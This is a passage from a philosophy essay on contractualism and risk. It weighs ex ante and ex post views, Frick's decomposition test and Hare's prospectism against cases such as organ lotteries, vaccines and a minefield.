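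The vaccine passes the test because doctors give each child an injection that is in that child's interest, and they never have to do anything further to the children for whom it fails. Forced experiments do not pass, because even if the draw is in everybody's interest, a doctor must afterwards experiment on a particular person whose prospects are now terrible. The test also explains Kamm's judgements about the ambulances. A driver who speeds may never face a choice about a visible pedestrian, but a driver who is forbidden to brake has orders to kill anyone who steps out at the wrong moment.

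This is a better account than the distinction between certain and uncertain harms, since it depends on what somebody will have to do, and to whom, rather than on how we describe a risk. It also answers Fried's question about Jane. Her earlier agreement shows that the first stage was reasonable, but the official who now proposes to kill her must also justify the killing.

Applying Frick's test to the organ lottery, however, only postpones the problem. At the last stage, a surgeon must either kill the person selected or let five patients die. The test forbids the lottery only if this killing cannot be justified to that person, which is the question Transplant raises. If the tie-breaking argument succeeds there, the killing passes the test. One person's great loss is enough to rule out forced experiments for minor benefits, but in a lottery that trades lives for lives, contractualists need an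 independent reason why the surgeon may not kill.

Another difficulty is that a policy may have no later stage. Suppose doctors could release a substance into the water that would kill 100 people at random, painlessly and unpredictably, and preserve their organs. The doctors would then only have to collect organs from people who had already died, and no one would ever have to kill an identified person. The decomposition test does not rule out this scheme, though it is hard to see why it would be better than a lottery with a computer and a list of names. If anything, it is worse, because nobody gets the chance to refuse.

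### Hare's argument from everyone's prospects

Caspar Hare, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that theories with constraints sometimes forbid what is expectedly best for everybody, and that such theories are mistaken. He reasons that when you deal with one person, it is fine to act in that person's expected interests. Your dealings with a group can consist of many dealings with individuals, so it should also be fine to act in the expected interests of everyone in the group.

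In one version of Footbridge, six people are shut in identical crates, five on the track and one on the bridge, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the crate off the bridge will stop the trolley and kill the person inside.

1. Ann has a one in six chance of being on the bridge. If you push, her chance of surviving is 5/6, and if you do not, it is 1/6.
2. If you were concerned only with Ann, you should therefore push.
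3. The same is true of each of the other five.
4. If an act is in the expected interests of each person it affects, you may perform it.
5. So you may push the crate, killing one person to save five.

Frick's test does not rule out pushing, since there is a single act and it is in everybody's interest when you perform it. Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* considers another reply, that perhaps you should defer now to the attitude you would have if you learned who was on the bridge. You know that you would then see that pushing was terrible for that person, whoever it turned out to be. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this view deferentialism, and the rival view, that we should go by people's prospects, prospectism. Hare describes the choice between them as "a difficult, open problem" but favours prospectism, since the improvement in everybody's chances must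 count for something.

The crates example does not yet justify killing a person whom we can see. Elizabeth Harman's *Review of The Limits of Kindness* (2015) describes how Hare tries to go further with a "morphing" argument for killing Amy to save Brian and Celia. He imagines a long series of possible worlds that starts with one in which Amy lives and ends with one in which she dies and the other two live. The people in neighbouring worlds differ very slightly, so each person has a counterpart in the next world. In each world some people are better off than their counterparts in the one before, and nobody is worse off. Hare argues that a decent person should therefore prefer each world to the one before. If preferences are transitive, that person should also prefer the last world to the first, and so kill Amy.

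Contractualists can resist this argument at the start. Amy must be given a reason that concerns her, and "each of your counterparts was at least as well off as the last" does not concern her. She gains nothing from somebody else being alive at the end of a long chain of imaginary people. Anyone who thinks that justification is owed to particular people should therefore reject the substitution.

The argument about the crates is harder to resist, because the people in it are real and all six would probably ask you to push. Its weak point is the premise that one may act in a person's expected interests. This is true of someone who cannot be asked, but a doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the operation would do that adult good. If one of the six shouted from a crate that nobody was to be pushed, the argument's second step would be less obvious. The young man in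 Transplant has refused, and the operation is not in his interest anyway. Hare's argument may therefore justify extracting the blood in Savulescu's Epidemic, where everyone is unconscious and has the same prospects, without justifying the surgeon. It would also justify an organ lottery that people could decline to join.

Even a voluntary lottery faces Kamm's worry about the pedestrian. A member whose number comes up will want to withdraw. If members keep the right to do so, few donors will come forward and nobody's prospects will improve. If they give up that right, surgeons will have to kill people who are begging to be let go. Good odds do not settle whether members' consent can bind them in this way.

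### Whose chances should count

The opaque boxes and crates also raise a different criticism of the ex ante view, that it treats our ignorance as a fact about the victim. Suppose 100 people are working in a minefield. One mine is still live and will seriously injure one of them unless another person, Z, disarms it, which will give Z pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, so if pneumonia counts as a loss of 1, the injury is a loss of 10. On the ex ante view, each worker has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10, and so an objection of 0.1. Z has an objection of 1 and may refuse. But if Z refuses, one of the workers will suffer the much worse injury, and most people think Z should help.

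In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) argues that when we discount a harm by its improbability, we should use the probability that somebody will suffer it, not the probability for each person considered alone. In the minefield that probability is 1, so we should not discount the injury at all. James reaches the same verdict by treating the case as an easy rescue, in which we do not divide each worker's claim by the number of workers. Otsuka's rule also saves the hostage in the opaque box. However, it would reject the second vaccine, since some child is virtually certain to die. It also does not protect anyone from the organ lottery, because it is equally certain that some patient will die without the lottery.

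Joe Horton (2017) argued that minimising the strongest individual complaint has implausible results under risk, whether we apply the rule ex ante or ex post. His *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) extended the attack to limited aggregation. Such arguments rely on repeated choices. Suppose you can either cure a person's migraine or remove a one in a billion risk of that person's death. Curing the migraine is plainly better for the person. But if you make the same choice for each of a billion people, you will have cured a billion migraines and left about one person to die, which limited aggregation forbids in a single choice. The argument counts against assuming that we may do to everyone whatever we may do to each person separately. It does not show that risk causes the conflict because, as Wu points out, the same conflict arises without risk.

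Steuwer tries to allow the second vaccine without accepting Rüger's verdict about the painted boxes. His article *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, meaning real chance in the world, but not by risk that exists only because we lack information. The person in the weak glass box is already doomed, whether or not we can see inside, so their complaint keeps its full strength. A child who receives a vaccine that may or may not work has a real chance of living, so the child's complaint is discounted.

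This matches many of our reactions, but it makes an odd distinction between lotteries. If the computer picks donors by a truly random process, each of us has a real chance of escaping until the draw. If it works through a list sealed last year, the first person on the list is already certain to be chosen. Steuwer's view would discount that person's complaint in the first case but not the second, although nobody living under the two lotteries could tell them apart. If the laws of nature fix everything in advance, there are no real chances to discount by, a difficulty that Steuwer discusses.

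Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, combines the two perspectives by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with, so a policy's risks matter even to those it never harms. Someone who dies for want of an organ and someone killed by the organ lottery both lose their lives, but the first has lived with a yearly risk of 500 in a million and the second with a risk of 100 in a million. The comparison therefore favors the lottery again, unless being killed by a surgeon strengthens the complaint.

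Walen (2020) argues in *Risks and weak aggregation* that it is a mistake to model risk the same way in every case. People sometimes have a duty to waive their claims for the sake of others, and when this removes any conflict between them, we should judge the risk ex ante. This would explain why we judge the vaccine and the lottery differently, if the children for whom the vaccine fails would have had a duty to waive their claims to the safer vaccine and the people selected for the lottery have no duty to give up their lives. But a theory of constraints has to supply that last judgement, since we could not learn it from anybody's prospects.

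None of these repairs has persuaded Fried. In her later paper *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, she grants that the ex ante version removes what she calls a paradox in Scanlon's original view, that whether an act is wrong depends on how it turns out. James accepts the corresponding result that moral luck is an illusion, so two equally careful drivers act equally well even if one of them kills somebody. But Fried thinks the change brings equally serious problems, which confine the theory to a few stylised cases that are "rarely encountered outside" the philosophical laboratory. This is plausible for regulation, because most policies impose unequal risks on people who benefit unequally. It is less damaging to a contractualist who only wants to know whether surgeons may kill one person to save several.

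More recent work has not settled whether contractualists should adopt the ex ante or the ex post version. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects the most popular forms of both and looks for a better way to combine limited aggregation with risk. Zameska, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, works with the ex post version and counts a harm in full whatever its probability. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, in the same journal, objects that the ex ante version cannot explain why we owe compensation to people whom risky practices injure. If their good prospects justified a policy to them, it is unclear what complaint they have when it injures them. Compensation helps make it tolerable to let ambulances speed or companies build towers, since an injured worker can at least receive a pension. The organ lottery could pay the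 families of the people it killed, but it could not compensate those people themselves.
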